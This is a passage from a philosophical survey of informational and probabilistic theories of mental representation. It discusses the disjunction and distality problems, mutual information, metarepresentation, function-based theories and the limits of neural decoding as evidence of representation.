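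The causal requirement excludes accidental correlations. A clock in Ottawa strikes twelve as Eliasmith goes to lunch in Montreal, but the clock doesn't make him go. Eliasmith follows the philosopher David Fair in taking causation to be a transfer of energy. He also excludes causes inside the nervous system's own computations, because a neuron usually depends most on the neurons that feed it, and those neurons would otherwise count as what it represents.

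Eliasmith explains error by comparing what a mental state depends on most over all conditions with what it depends on most in a particular condition. Over all conditions, DOG depends most on dogs. On a particular dark evening it may depend most on the cat in the garden, and because the two differ, DOG misrepresents the cat. He rejects "dogs or this cat" as the referent because, over all conditions, this cat has a higher dependence with another state, CAT. Nor can the referent be "dogs, or this cat on a dark evening", because we can't measure a dependence over all conditions for something that exists only in one of them. His first argument works only for an animal that has a CAT state, so it gives no reason to exclude the cat for an animal that has never learned to tell cats from dogs.

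Eliasmith also wants to replace the division between correct and incorrect representations with a scale of accuracy at a given degree of precision. Somebody who has seen a black dog can report that it was black, and perhaps that it was a dark black, but will pick the wrong colour swatch if the questions become fine enough. If any wrong property made a representation false, we would never represent anything correctly. The scale is sensible for colours and positions, but less helpful for DOG and the cat, where the question was why the state counts as inaccurate about a cat rather than accurate about something that dogs and cats share.

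### Does Shannon's theory assign contents?

All these theories use measures from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Philosophers usually hold that this theory concerns only amounts of information, not content. Dretske held this view, and many later writers repeat it, often citing Shannon's remark that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". If this view is right, Usher and Eliasmith have added a theory of content to the mathematics. Two recent papers argue that the mathematics already involves content, but they disagree about where that content comes from.

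Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, finds content in the probabilities. He points out that Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park developed much the same mathematics as Shannon to work out what German messages meant. They used pointwise mutual information to measure how far a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Like Skyrms, Isaac takes the content to be the whole list of these values, but he applies this to any event, not only to signals. Smoke, for example, has high values for fire, danger and poor visibility.

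One objection is that the measure is symmetric, so fire would mean smoke as much as smoke means fire. Isaac answers that an event means a change in probabilities, not another event, and that this change has no meaning of its own. This gives meaning a direction only in a weak sense, because fire still has its own list with a high value for smoke. To separate signs from what they signify, he sorts events by how organisms use them. Smoke is the sign because it is easy to notice, and fire is what it signifies because it matters for survival.

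Isaac finds support in computational linguistics. Bullinaria and Levy represented each word by a list of values for the words that occur near it in a large body of text, and tested the results on tasks such as synonym questions from an English examination. The best representation was a list of pointwise values with the negative ones set to zero. The unaltered list, which Isaac's theory describes, did worst. Isaac blames gaps in the data, where a rare pair of words may get a large negative value by chance. Even if he is right, the test concerns what words indicate about other words, which he accepts isn't the same as what they mean about the world.

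Isaac's theory leaves as little room for error as Skyrms's, because smoke that comes from damp grass without a fire still means only that fire is more probable. He suggests that an event could misrepresent if the probabilities changed over time, so that its list no longer matched the world, but he leaves the details to future work.

Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, argues that philosophers have misread Shannon, whose remark about meaning concerned the messages that a source produces, not the signals that carry them. An engineer who wants to transmit English text efficiently needs to know how often each letter occurs, but not what the sentences are about. The signals that carry the text do stand for its letters, as a dot in Morse code stands for E. If a code turns heads into 1 and tails into 0, the receiver can reconstruct the tosses from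 the signal 101 because it stands for heads, tails, heads. One of Shannon's main theorems gives the smallest average number of binary symbols needed to describe the output of a source. Mann argues that the theorem makes no sense unless the symbols stand for that output.

Mann agrees with the usual view about mutual information itself. Astronomers use it to relate the shapes of galaxies to their surroundings, and nobody thinks that a galaxy is a signal. Biologists distinguish signals, which exist because they inform a receiver, from cues, which are informative by accident. The honeybee's waggle dance is a signal about food, while the sun's position is a cue that bees use to navigate. Mutual information can't be used to distinguish the two. But Mann argues that some theorems of communication theory apply only to signals, because they assume a sender that can adjust its code to cope with noise.

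Mann's argument gives little help to theories like Usher's. On his account, the code determines what a signal represents, rather than the strength of a correlation, and it does so because somebody designed the sender and receiver, or selection shaped them, to do a job together. He also cautions that engineers' use of words such as "represent" and "describe" doesn't prove that their signals have content in the philosopher's sense. In a related objection, Artiga and Sebastián argue that even if theories based on dependence correctly picked out what each representation is about, they wouldn't explain why a neuron represents anything at all when most things that carry information don't.

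### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián also doubt that the strongest dependence picks out the right content. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, so a predator that avoids bees tends to avoid droneflies too. Suppose each insect triggers the predator's avoidance state with probability 0.6, and 40% of the insects it meets are bees and 60% are droneflies. The probability of a bee given the state is then 0.24/0.6 = 0.4. Intuitively, the state represents bees and is wrong 60% of the time. But a bee is no more likely than a dronefly to trigger the state, so the first condition fails and the theory can't assign it this content.

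The alarm state shows that the theory allows a state to be wrong more often than right. If bees triggered the avoidance state with a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.6, the state would meet the first condition for bees and still be wrong about 60% of the time. The theory has trouble only when the wrong cause triggers the state at least as reliably as the right one. At 0.6, the avoidance state is equally probable with bees and droneflies, so if those are the only possibilities, it carries no information about which is present. If there were also other insects that never triggered it, the state would carry some information about which insect is present, but it would still be equally probable with bees and droneflies.

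Droneflies could even come to trigger the state more reliably than bees do. When mimics become common, predators may find it worth the risk to attack anything that looks like a bee. Bees would then benefit from looking different, and might evolve to do so. On the first condition, the state could then no longer represent bees, and droneflies would be the better candidate. Rupert seems willing to accept this kind of result. He discusses females that choose mates using a state that correlates better with males of another species than with males of their own, and suggests that the state may represent those other males.

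Artiga and Sebastián object that the predator's behaviour would then be a mystery, since droneflies are harmless food and a predator that represents an insect as a dronefly would have no reason to refuse it. A defender could answer that the predator avoids these insects because bees stung it or its ancestors, which is a fact about the past and needn't fix what the state represents now. This explains the behaviour, but the content of the state no longer helps to explain it.

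Eliasmith's requirement that dependence be measured over all stimulus conditions gives a better reply in some cases. If the predator could tell the insects apart up close, its internal state might depend more strongly on bees than on droneflies over all conditions, even if it often made mistakes at a distance. The objection therefore needs a predator that can't tell them apart under any conditions. One might say that such a predator represents only things that look like bees. Artiga and Sebastián find this plausible for simple animals but not for people, who can think about bees even if most of the insects they call bees are droneflies. But people can learn to tell the two apart by closer inspection, which weakens the example. Appearances are a more general difficulty, since the look of a bee may trigger a state at least as reliably as a bee does.

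### Does content shift with base rates?

Artiga and Sebastián also use the droneflies to argue that these theories make content depend heavily on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's state represents. For Usher's theory this is mostly wrong. Its first condition contains only probabilities of the state given a thing, and the number of bees doesn't affect how reliably a bee triggers the state. When bees die, the proportion of errors changes. A state that represents bees can occur more often with droneflies than with bees only if droneflies are more common, but that affects how often the state is wrong, not what it represents.

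The second condition looks more vulnerable, because P(S|R) does depend on how common S is. By Bayes' theorem, P(S|R) = P(R|S) P(S) / P(R). Substituting this on both sides and cancelling P(Sᵢ) gives

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) / P(Rᵢ) > P(Rⱼ | Sᵢ) / P(Rⱼ)

Base rates now enter only through P(Rᵢ) and P(Rⱼ), the overall probabilities of the two states. Each of these is an average over occasions with Sᵢ and occasions without it. Writing them out in this way and simplifying gives

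P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) / P(Rᵢ | not Sᵢ) > P(Rⱼ | Sᵢ) / P(Rⱼ | not Sᵢ)

The probability of Sᵢ no longer appears, so killing bees can't change which state represents bees, as long as the other things the animal meets stay in the same proportions to one another.

But changing those proportions can change what a state represents. Suppose an animal has two states that dogs trigger nine times in ten. Foxes trigger the first state three times in ten, and sheep trigger the second equally often. If 20% of encounters are with dogs, 20% with foxes and 10% with sheep, the probability of a dog is 0.75 given the first state and 0.86 given the second. Only the second represents dogs. If the percentages for foxes and sheep are swapped, only the first does, although nothing in the animal has changed. So the charge has some force, because killing other animals that trigger a state may change its content, even though killing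 the animals it represents can't.

Base rates can also affect the probabilities through the conditions in which things appear. A dog triggers DOG less often at night, so P(DOG | dog) is lower for an animal that meets most dogs in the dark. Usher suggests using a neutral context, in which the circumstances that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. He points out that the theory needs only the order of the probabilities, so nobody has to count every possible situation, but someone still has to decide which mixture of circumstances is neutral.

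The charge is more justified against Eliasmith's theory, because average mutual information depends directly on how common each thing is. Suppose that 20% of insects are bees and 30% are droneflies, that each triggers the state with a probability of 0.6, and that other insects never do. The state then shares 0.072 bits with the presence of a bee and 0.127 bits with the presence of a dronefly. The dependence is stronger for droneflies only because they are more common, and if the two percentages were swapped, it would be stronger for bees.

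### One state with two contents, two states with one

In Usher's theory, each state represents at most one thing and each thing has at most one state that represents it. Artiga and Sebastián think both limits are wrong, and their first example is colour. The human eye has three types of cone cell, each of which adds up the light from a broad range of wavelengths. Two surfaces that reflect different mixtures of light can therefore produce the same response in all three types. If colours are ways of reflecting light, these surfaces have different colours, which vision scientists call metamers.

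Suppose that one metamer triggers a state in the visual cortex with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.89. By the first condition, the state can represent only the first colour, and every response to the second is an error. It seems more natural that the state represents either colour. But the probability of the state given "the first or the second" lies between 0.89 and 0.90, so the disjunction is excluded because the first colour alone gives the state a higher probability. The same averaging that excluded "dog or fox" as the content of DOG here excludes a disjunction that we want to keep. A defender could put the whole class of matching surfaces into the candidate set and leave out its members, but the theory gives no reason to do this for colours and not for dogs and foxes.

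The second example is the intersensory redundancy hypothesis, according to which infants benefit from getting the same information through sight and hearing. They might be better at perceiving that an object keeps moving along its path behind a screen if they can also hear it move. If one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track the object's path, but the path is even slightly more probable given the visual network's activity than given the auditory network's, the second condition implies that the auditory network doesn't represent the path. Artiga and Sebastián object that a theory of content shouldn't rule out such a hypothesis by definition, whether or not experiments support it.

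The condition causes problems even within one sense, because many neurons in a macaque's brain respond to faces and at most one of them can make a face most probable. Eliasmith allows a set of neurons to count as a single representation, which helps with a population of face-selective cells. This helps less with sight and hearing, because the hypothesis concerns two sources that can each inform the infant separately. Rupert's theory avoids the problem because it has no second condition, but without that condition the concept MAMMAL represented dogs.

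Rupert foresaw the trouble with metamers and amended his theory to allow for ties. A state represents two or more kinds if they trigger it about equally often and every other kind triggers it substantially less often. If two metamers trigger a state at rates of 0.90 and 0.89, and other colours trigger it at a rate of only 0.20, the state represents both metamers. The greatest surprise reduction model similarly gives a signal two contents when their values are equal, or too close to separate given the noise in the system. Replacing "greater than" with "at least as great as" in the second condition would also let two states represent the same thing.

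Artiga and Sebastián give two answers. The first, that ambiguous and redundant representations often involve unequal probabilities, is only partly convincing. Rupert asks only for rough equality, although a word or concept with one common use and one rare use would still be a problem. The second answer, which is harder to meet, is that bees and droneflies also trigger the predator's state equally often, so the amended theory implies that the state represents bees or droneflies. The theory then faces the disjunction problem again, because the predator is never wrong about a dronefly.

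The two cases seem to differ in the consequences of treating the things alike. An animal that confuses two metamers usually loses nothing, but a predator that takes a dronefly for a bee misses a meal. The probabilities that connect the states with their causes can be exactly the same in both cases, so they don't capture this difference. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that the function of a state, or the role it plays in the rest of the system, could account for it.

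## Why mutual information favours near causes and fine descriptions

The theories so far compare things that trigger a state on different occasions, such as dogs and foxes. But on any single occasion, a state has a chain of causes. A face reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, the retina drives cells in the thalamus (a relay between the eyes and the cortex), and several steps later a face-selective neuron fires. If the neuron is about whatever it depends on most, it could be about any of the later links in this chain instead of the face.

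### Information lost along a chain

Let O be an object, N a nearer cause and R a state, and suppose O is connected to R only through N. Four steps show that R shares at least as much information with N as with O.

1. Ask how much information R carries about O and N together. We can count what R shares with N and then add what it shares with O once we know N, or start with O instead. The total is the same either way: I(R;N) + I(R;O|N) = I(R;O) + I(R;N|O).
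2. Once we know N, learning O tells us nothing more about R, so I(R;O|N) = 0.
3. That leaves I(R;N) = I(R;O) + I(R;N|O).
4. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(R;N) ≥ I(R;O).

This is the data-processing inequality. The two sides are equal only if, once we know O, learning N gives us no further information about R, as when the object always produces the near cause and nothing else does.

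Suppose that a face is present half of the time, that the pattern on the retina matches the facts nine times in ten, and that the neuron matches the pattern nine times in ten. These are the error rates of the face detector and the device that copied it, so the neuron shares 0.531 bits with the pattern and is right about the face 82% of the time. The uncertainty that remains about the face is

0.82 × log₂ (1/0.82) + 0.18 × log₂ (1/0.18) = 0.235 + 0.445 = 0.680 bits

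so the neuron shares only 0.320 bits with the face. The missing 0.211 bits are the term I(R;N|O). They arise because the neuron follows the pattern even when the pattern and the face disagree.

Usher's theory compares particular values rather than averages over whole variables, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly, but a simpler argument does. The probability that the neuron fires given a face is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is a weighted average of its probabilities of firing with the pattern (0.9) and without it (0.1). An average can't exceed the higher of the two, so the pattern does better than the face on Usher's first condition.

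### The distality problem

The distality problem is the difficulty of explaining why a state represents an object and not a nearer link in the causal chain. Artiga and Sebastián raise it using the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that most neuroscientists take to represent faces. Suppose that a network there fires strongly when there is a face, and that a face is the most likely thing to be present when it fires. Some cells in the thalamus are also active whenever the person sees a face, and the network will normally depend on them even more than on the face. If a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly, then the network represents activity in the thalamus instead of faces.

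Even if we could exclude brain states, the theory would give a definite but wrong answer. We recognise faces by their look, so the network probably depends on things that look like faces at least as much as on faces. It depends still more on the particular features by which we recognise that look, and more again on causes closer to the brain.

Artiga and Sebastián base this claim on what is plausible about the brain. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* (2019) offers a proof, and treats the distality problem together with the disjunction problem. It considers theories that determine the content of a state only from a list of its possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with the state. A theory passes the disjunction test if at least one assignment of probabilities leads it to give the state the content "dog" rather than "fox" or "dog or fox". It passes the distality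 test if at least one assignment leads it to give the state a middle link in a causal chain as its content, rather than a nearer or a farther link. The assignment needn't be realistic, which makes the tests easy to pass and failure a serious problem for a theory.

| Rule for when a state is about a thing | Passes on disjunction | Passes on distality |
|---|---|---|
| the state makes the thing certain | no | no |
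| the thing makes the state certain | yes | no |
| each raises the other's probability | yes | no |
| given the state, the thing is more probable than any rival | no | yes |
| given the thing, the state is more probable than given any rival | yes | no |
| the state raises the thing's probability by the largest difference | yes | no |
| the thing raises the state's probability by the largest difference | yes | no |

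None of these rules passes both tests. Roche and Sober also join the rules with "and" or "or" in 240 ways, and none of the hybrids passes both. Usher's second condition doesn't help, because the near cause already scores higher than the object on the first.

Simple arithmetic explains much of why mutual information favours near causes and fine descriptions. Given the state, the probability of "dog or fox" is the sum of the probabilities of a dog and a fox, so choosing the most probable cause always favours the disjunction. If we instead compare how probable the state is given each cause, the value for "dog or fox" is an average of the values for a dog and a fox, so the value for a dog can be higher. But the probability of the state given a dog is itself an average, over occasions when the dog produces a certain pattern on the retina and occasions when it doesn't. The comparison that favours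 "dog" over "dog or fox" therefore also favours the retinal pattern over "dog".

Mutual information does no better. Roche and Sober consider a theory that first finds the variable that shares the most information with the state, such as whether there is a face, and then uses pointwise values to choose between "face" and "no face". But by the data-processing inequality, the state shares at least as much information with the near cause as with whether there is a face, so the first step can't favour the face over the near cause.

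They did find one rule that passes both tests. It squares the probability of a thing given the state, subtracts the square of its ordinary probability, and chooses the thing with the greatest difference. They don't think this is the right theory, since nothing explains why one should square the probabilities rather than cube them. The rule also fails if we add the natural assumption that dogs and foxes both make the state more probable. Each then has a positive score, and squaring their combined probability adds a further positive term, so "dog or fox" always scores higher than either alone. Still, the example shows that their result covers a large family of probabilistic theories but not every possible one.

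### Fine descriptions and bundles

The same four steps give a parallel result about detail. Let V be a detailed variable, such as the species of an animal, and let G be a coarser version of it, such as whether the animal is a dog. Whoever knows V also knows G, so G adds nothing once we know V. Therefore

I(R;V) = I(R;G) + I(R;V|G)

and the coarser version never carries more information about the state. Adding a second variable W can't reduce the information either, since

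I(R;V,W) = I(R;V) + I(R;W|V)

The DOG population from the earlier example responds to 80% of dogs and 20% of foxes. Suppose half of the dogs are large, and that large dogs trigger it 90% of the time and small dogs 70% of the time.

| Variable | Information shared with DOG |
|---|---|
| "dog or fox", or neither | 0.389 bits |
| dog, or not | 0.401 bits |
| dog, fox, or neither | 0.463 bits |
| large dog, small dog, fox, or neither | 0.473 bits |

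The preference for detail helps separate dogs from foxes, but it also makes the content of DOG too specific. The variable that separates dogs from foxes has more mutual information with DOG than the one that groups them together, and of its values, dogs have the highest pointwise mutual information with DOG. Dividing the variable further by size makes DOG represent large dogs, and dividing it again by distance or lighting could make DOG represent large dogs close by in good light. The only limit on the mutual information is the entropy of DOG, 0.680 bits, which a variable reaches when it includes everything that affects whether DOG is active.

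Maximizing mutual information can also add unrelated facts to a state's content. The neuron that added ten spikes for a face and one for a lit lamp carried 1 bit about the face and 2 bits about the face and the lamp together. If its content is whatever it carries the most information about, with no restriction on the candidates, the neuron represents the pair, although the monkey's only readout ignored the lamp.

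Variables can tie for the highest mutual information. In the chain from face to neuron, the pattern shares 0.531 bits with the neuron, and so does the pair of pattern and face, because the face adds nothing once we know the pattern. Relabelling a variable also produces ties. If an object is always somewhere to the right of the midline, its angle and the square of its angle determine each other, so a population of neurons carries equal information about both. Eliasmith breaks the tie sensibly, but without using information, by saying that the population represents position because position is a standard quantity in the sciences and position squared isn't.

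### Shorter lists of candidates

Most replies restrict the set of candidate referents. Eliasmith, for example, excludes causes inside the nervous system's own computations. He concedes that without this exclusion his rule would lead to "a kind of solipsism", and argues that a theory of representation should look for referents outside the representing system because it describes how that system relates to what it represents.

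This excludes the thalamus but not the light that reaches the eye, which is as external as the face and closer to the neuron. Among the remaining candidates, mutual information still ranks the light at least as high as the face, by the data-processing inequality.

The exclusion may also be circular. Some philosophers hold that we can't say what a brain computes without saying what its states represent. If they are right, Eliasmith needs to know which states are representations before his theory can tell him what they represent. Others define computation without mentioning content, and he could adopt such a definition.

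Artiga and Sebastián pose a dilemma for Rupert's restriction to natural kinds. If a natural kind is any kind that a successful science uses, near causes remain candidates for content, because optics studies photons and physiology studies types of neural activity. A stricter definition might exclude near causes, but then nothing could represent them, and some cognitive states seem to. The restriction works better against bundles such as "large dog close by in good light" or the pair of a face and a lamp, since no science uses such kinds. But the restriction itself excludes these bundles, and mutual information is used only to choose among the kinds that remain. The maximal mutual information theory instead narrows the candidates by causal-role function.

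### States about other states

Someone who sees a tomato can think that there is something red in front of her, and she can also think that she is seeing red. The second thought is a metarepresentation, a representation of another representation. Under Eliasmith's rule, no state could be about another inner state in the same computation. In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga object that this would refute higher-order theories of consciousness by definition. These theories hold that an experience is conscious only if the person also represents herself as having it, and evidence should decide whether they are false. Usher hints at a restriction to "objective world properties", which might do no better, since it could also exclude colours, money and other people's thoughts.

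Without any such restriction, Usher's theory counts ordinary perception as metarepresentation. When a person sees a moving red object, separate parts of the visual system process its colour and motion, and a later state combines the results. If the object affects the later state only through the earlier colour and motion states, the later state shares at least as much information with that pair as with the object. Usher's theory then implies that the later state represents the two earlier ones. Sebastián and Artiga support this argument with a form of the data-processing inequality on which the object shares at least as much information with the earlier states as with the later one. The argument needs the corresponding inequality for the information shared by the later state, which also holds because the object affects that state only through the earlier ones.

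They also describe a case in which the theory errs in the opposite direction. Suppose a state M is about the person's seeing red, and a smell that usually accompanies red things can also trigger M directly. Sometimes the person's visual system misses a red thing, but the smell triggers M anyway. If this happens often enough, red things make M more probable than seeing red does, and by Usher's first condition M is about red things. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the smell gives red things a second connection with M.

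The philosopher Rosa Cao, commenting on an earlier version of Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, thinks this begs the question. If M tracks red things better than it tracks seeing red, it is unclear why M should count as a metarepresentation at all. The case is a weak objection until someone gives an independent reason to count it as one. But it is odd that what a thought is about should depend on whether red things happen to smell.

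Cao also defends Skyrms's account, on which content is the whole list of probability changes. Both near and distant causes can appear in the list, so we don't have to choose between them. Sebastián and Artiga reply that a perception of red and a thought about seeing red might then have nearly the same list. Cao sees no difficulty in applying one formula to both. She says that if some of the states in a list are themselves representations, we have found a metarepresentation. By that standard, though, almost any late stage of vision would be a metarepresentation.

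One could reply that many mental states represent nearer causes than we thought. A frog's state might represent a pattern of light, and this would still explain why the frog snaps. Sebastián and Artiga argue that this reply is much less attractive for metarepresentation, because a thought about the world and a thought about one's own experience explain different behaviour. Someone who thinks that there is something red may reach for the tomato, while someone who thinks that she is seeing red may check whether the lamp is tinted.

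### Many patterns, one object

Perceptual constancy is the ability to see a property as the same even when the signals reaching the senses change. A tomato looks red in sunshine and indoors, and a person doesn't seem to shrink as she walks away. Cao argues that constancy undermines the case for near causes. Many different patterns on the retina lead to the same later state, so the state may depend more on the object than on any one pattern.

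Ryder, who also commented on the earlier version, makes a similar point about moving red objects. The earlier version compared the object with the motion state alone. Many moving things aren't red, so the motion state often occurs without the later state, and the moving red object predicts the later state better than the motion state does. The newer version compares the object with the colour and motion states together. The data-processing inequality applies only to a near cause that includes every route from the object to the later state.

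Dividing the near cause in the chain of two 10% errors into three patterns, one for each of three kinds of lighting, shows how much constancy helps. A red object is present half the time, and it then produces one of the patterns nine times in ten, each equally often. When no red object is present, other things produce one of the patterns one time in ten. The neuron fires nine times in ten when any of the patterns occurs, and one time in ten otherwise.

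| Candidate | Information shared with the neuron | Probability of firing, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| one particular pattern | 0.104 bits | 0.90 |
| the red object | 0.320 bits | 0.82 |
| any of the three patterns | 0.531 bits | 0.90 |

Cao is right if we compare the object with single patterns and use mutual information as the measure. Each pattern is absent on two thirds of the occasions when the object is present, because the lighting produces a different pattern. On Usher's measure, however, constancy doesn't help the object at all, because each pattern makes the neuron more likely to fire than the object does. Sebastián and Artiga don't dispute the claim about single patterns, but they point out that "any of the three patterns" still scores higher than the object.

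It seems reasonable to exclude the disjunction of the three patterns from the candidate set as artificial, since the patterns may have little in common except that red things produce them and the neuron responds to them. But metamers are also a mixed collection, and we wanted to keep their disjunction. Any criterion for treating the two cases differently must not depend on what the state represents.

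Peter Schulte holds that a perceptual state can represent a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produces the state and two further conditions are met. One of these, a naturalness condition, is meant to deal with a disjunction problem. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, a reply to Schulte, objects that this condition is ad hoc. It also objects that the core of his proposal is a narrower version of one that Dretske made in 1986, and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it.

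Of the purely statistical replies, this one gives information the largest role. If we have an independent reason to compare the object only with single patterns, mutual information picks out the object, because the same object produces different patterns under different lighting.

### Functions and explanations of success

Karen Neander answers the distality problem with response functions. On her theory, if a system has the etiological function of producing a perceptual state in response to something, the state represents that thing. Suppose that natural selection favoured monkeys whose brains responded to faces. Their brains responded to faces by responding to patterns of light, not the other way round. Responding to the light was a means of responding to the face, so the state represents the face.

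The neuron still shares more information with the pattern than with faces, but on this theory that doesn't affect what it represents. The only part of information the theory keeps is a causal relation. States of this kind must have occurred in response to faces often enough in the past for selection to act on it. The means-end relation also depends on this history to give the right content. A metarepresentation of seeing red responds to red things by responding to the state of seeing red, so the means-end relation alone would make it about red things. Neander would have to say that selection favoured it for responding to the inner state. Sebastián and Artiga expect functional theories in general to face this difficulty, because one can ask why a state's function concerns something outside rather than another inner state.

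Shea looks at how a correlation helps a system perform its task. Suppose a neuron's firing makes a monkey turn its eyes, and this is useful because there is a face to look at. The firing also correlates with the retinal pattern, but that correlation helps only because the pattern correlates with the face. The correlation with the face explains the monkey's success directly, so on Shea's account the neuron represents the face.

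Requiring a correlation to explain why behaviour succeeds also narrows down some of the bundles. The neuron that responds to both faces and lamps correlates with the lamp, but that correlation doesn't explain why turning towards faces succeeds. If a rabbit does equally well by freezing for large and small dogs, the dog's size is excluded too. But the requirement doesn't decide between "dog" and "predator", since both seem to explain the rabbit's survival directly.

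Cao reports that Shea handles metarepresentation by using counterfactuals to identify which correlation contributes to the task. For example, if M helps a person to correct mistakes in her own vision, we can imagine that M is still correlated with the inner state of seeing red but no longer with red things. If M would still help her to find mistakes, its correlation with the inner state is what matters.

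Information therefore plays a larger role in Shea's theory than in Neander's. A state must carry correlational information about what it represents, and the theory uses that correlation to explain the system's success. But the strongest correlation doesn't determine the content, and the theory would assign the wrong content if it did.

Artiga and Sebastián suspect that information may add nothing to the explanation once a function is specific enough to pick out the right link in the causal chain. They question how correlation could explain what states represent if states usually correlate best with near causes yet represent distant ones. Cao doesn't find this worrying. A theory that explains content by function alone would still explain it in natural terms, and scientists could still use correlations as evidence about functions, which are often harder to observe. She also mentions Shea's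 suggestion that some states have the function of carrying information, in which case function and information would be part of the same explanation.

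## Information a state carries and information the system uses

Anything that has causes and effects carries information about them. A face-selective neuron does, and so do footprints, tree rings and the paint on a laboratory wall, which fades in sunlight. Of these, only the neuron is a plausible representation. Artiga and Sebastián object that theories like Usher's don't explain this difference. They call the question of why a state represents anything at all "metasemantic", and compare it with a question about consciousness. If we knew why a person experiences blue rather than red, we still wouldn't know why any of her brain activity is conscious.

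Later work might fill the gap, but Artiga and Sebastián doubt that it could do so with statistical dependence alone, because dependence is about as common as having a weight and so can't distinguish representations from other things.

A defender of the informational theory could let cognitive scientists identify which states are representations and use the theory only to explain what each one is about. This position is coherent, but it gives up part of the theory's original ambition, since information would no longer explain what makes a state a representation. It also leaves open how the scientists should identify representations.

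### A computer and its case

Suppose a computer uses a camera to look for an object that is equally likely to be in any of eight places, so the object's location has an entropy of 3 bits. The computer records the right place nine times in ten, and otherwise records one of the other seven at random. Given the record, there are 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether it is right. The one-in-ten chance that the object is in one of the other seven places adds 0.1 × log₂ 7 = 0.281 bits. The record therefore leaves 0.750 bits of uncertainty about the location and carries 2.250 bits of information about it.

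Light from the object also strikes the computer's metal case, where single photons can excite electrons or break chemical bonds, leaving marks that differ slightly depending on where the light came from. If someone with perfect instruments could always work out the object's location from these marks, they would carry the full 3 bits of information about it, more than the record does. But the computer can use its record to send a robot arm to the place recorded there, while nothing in the computer responds to the marks.

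The marks are more delicate than the record, because a less exact measurement of the case would miss them but still detect the record. However, whether a measurement is exact enough depends on who or what is measuring, so anyone who discounts the marks as too delicate is already appealing to a possible reader. Durability isn't enough either, since tree rings are visible to the naked eye.

Mutual information can also stay the same when a system's knowledge increases. Suppose a computer uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer gains a useful account of itself, but its mutual information with itself is just its entropy, H(X), which needn't rise as it draws. We could instead measure the mutual information between the processor and the part of memory that holds the diagram, and this does rise. But we would choose that part because the computer keeps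 the diagram there for later use.

### The experimenter and the brain as receivers

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they measure information in brains, because they are usually the ones who extract it. Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) describes a neuron that fires 50 times a second when an animal sees green and 100 times a second when it sees blue. The cells that receive its output treat any rate above 50 as 50, so they can't tell the two colours apart, although an experimenter with an electrode can.

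*Is Neuroimaging Measuring Information in the Brain?* (2016), by Lee de-Wit and colleagues, distinguishes the "experimenter-as-receiver" from the "cortex-as-receiver". Heemskerk reports their complaint that much of cognitive neuroscience asks how we can interpret recorded activity, when the central question is how the rest of the brain can interpret it. The experimenter recovers part of the information the activity carries, but it is an open question how much of that part is also available to the brain.

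The complaint applies especially to multivariate pattern analysis, or decoding. In a simple version, a person lies in a scanner and looks at stripes that tilt left on some trials and right on others. The scanner measures activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. If a region contains 100 voxels, its activity on each trial is a point in a 100-dimensional space. A program called a classifier uses some of the trials to find a boundary between the left-tilt points and the right-tilt points. The experimenters then test the classifier on the remaining trials. If it identifies the tilt more often than expected by chance, the region carries information about tilt.

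Decoding can reveal information that older methods miss because they average activity over a whole region, which hides differences in the pattern. Haxby and colleagues showed in 2001 that activity in the visual pathway along the underside of the brain carries information about faces even outside the fusiform face area, which researchers had described as a specialised face module.

Many researchers go further and infer that a region represents whatever they can decode from it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They first reconstruct the reasoning behind it. If a region represents the tilt of the stripes in a code that the brain can read, there must be some way to decode the tilt from the region. A very flexible classifier can find patterns that no neuron could use, so most researchers use linear classifiers,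 which only add up weighted signals and compare the total with a threshold. A single neuron could do roughly the same with its inputs, so if a linear classifier succeeds, the information seems to be in a form that the brain can use.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier can be plausible as a model of a neuron and still pick up information that no neuron uses. The classifier will exploit almost any difference between the two sets of trials. The primary visual cortex, V1, is a good test because so much is known about it. Its cells respond to orientation, and cells with similar preferences lie together in narrow columns. Orientation is easy to decode from scans of V1, but the voxels are too coarse to show the columns. The classifier may depend on slight imbalances in the number of columns of each kind in a voxel, on a bias in the large-scale map of the visual field, or on activity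 produced by the edges of the striped image the subject sees. So even where the brain represents the decoded feature, we don't know that the classifier relies on the signals that represent it.

Comparing decoding accuracy across regions can also mislead. Seymour and colleagues classified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from the motion area V5, even though most cells in V5 respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 do. Failed decoding is also weak evidence that a region lacks a representation. Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode the identity of a face from scans of the anterior face patches in macaques, although recordings from single neurons show that these patches carry a lot of information about identity.

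One could object that decodability must still be some evidence. It is, but how much depends on how often decoding also succeeds in regions that don't represent the feature:

odds after success = odds before × P(success | represented) / P(success | not represented)

If decoding succeeded in 80% of the regions that represent a feature and 60% of those that don't, a success would raise the probability that a region represents the feature from 0.5 to only 0.57. Nobody knows the real figures, but the more kinds of difference a classifier can use, the closer the ratio of the two success rates gets to 1. This suggests that the dictum overstates the strength of the evidence, and Ritchie and colleagues do allow decoding a role alongside other evidence.

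### When decoding predicts behaviour

A better test is whether the decoded information predicts what the person does. Williams and colleagues could decode shape category from a later visual region only on trials where people answered correctly, but they could decode it from earlier visual areas equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. This suggests that only the information in the later region guides the answer.

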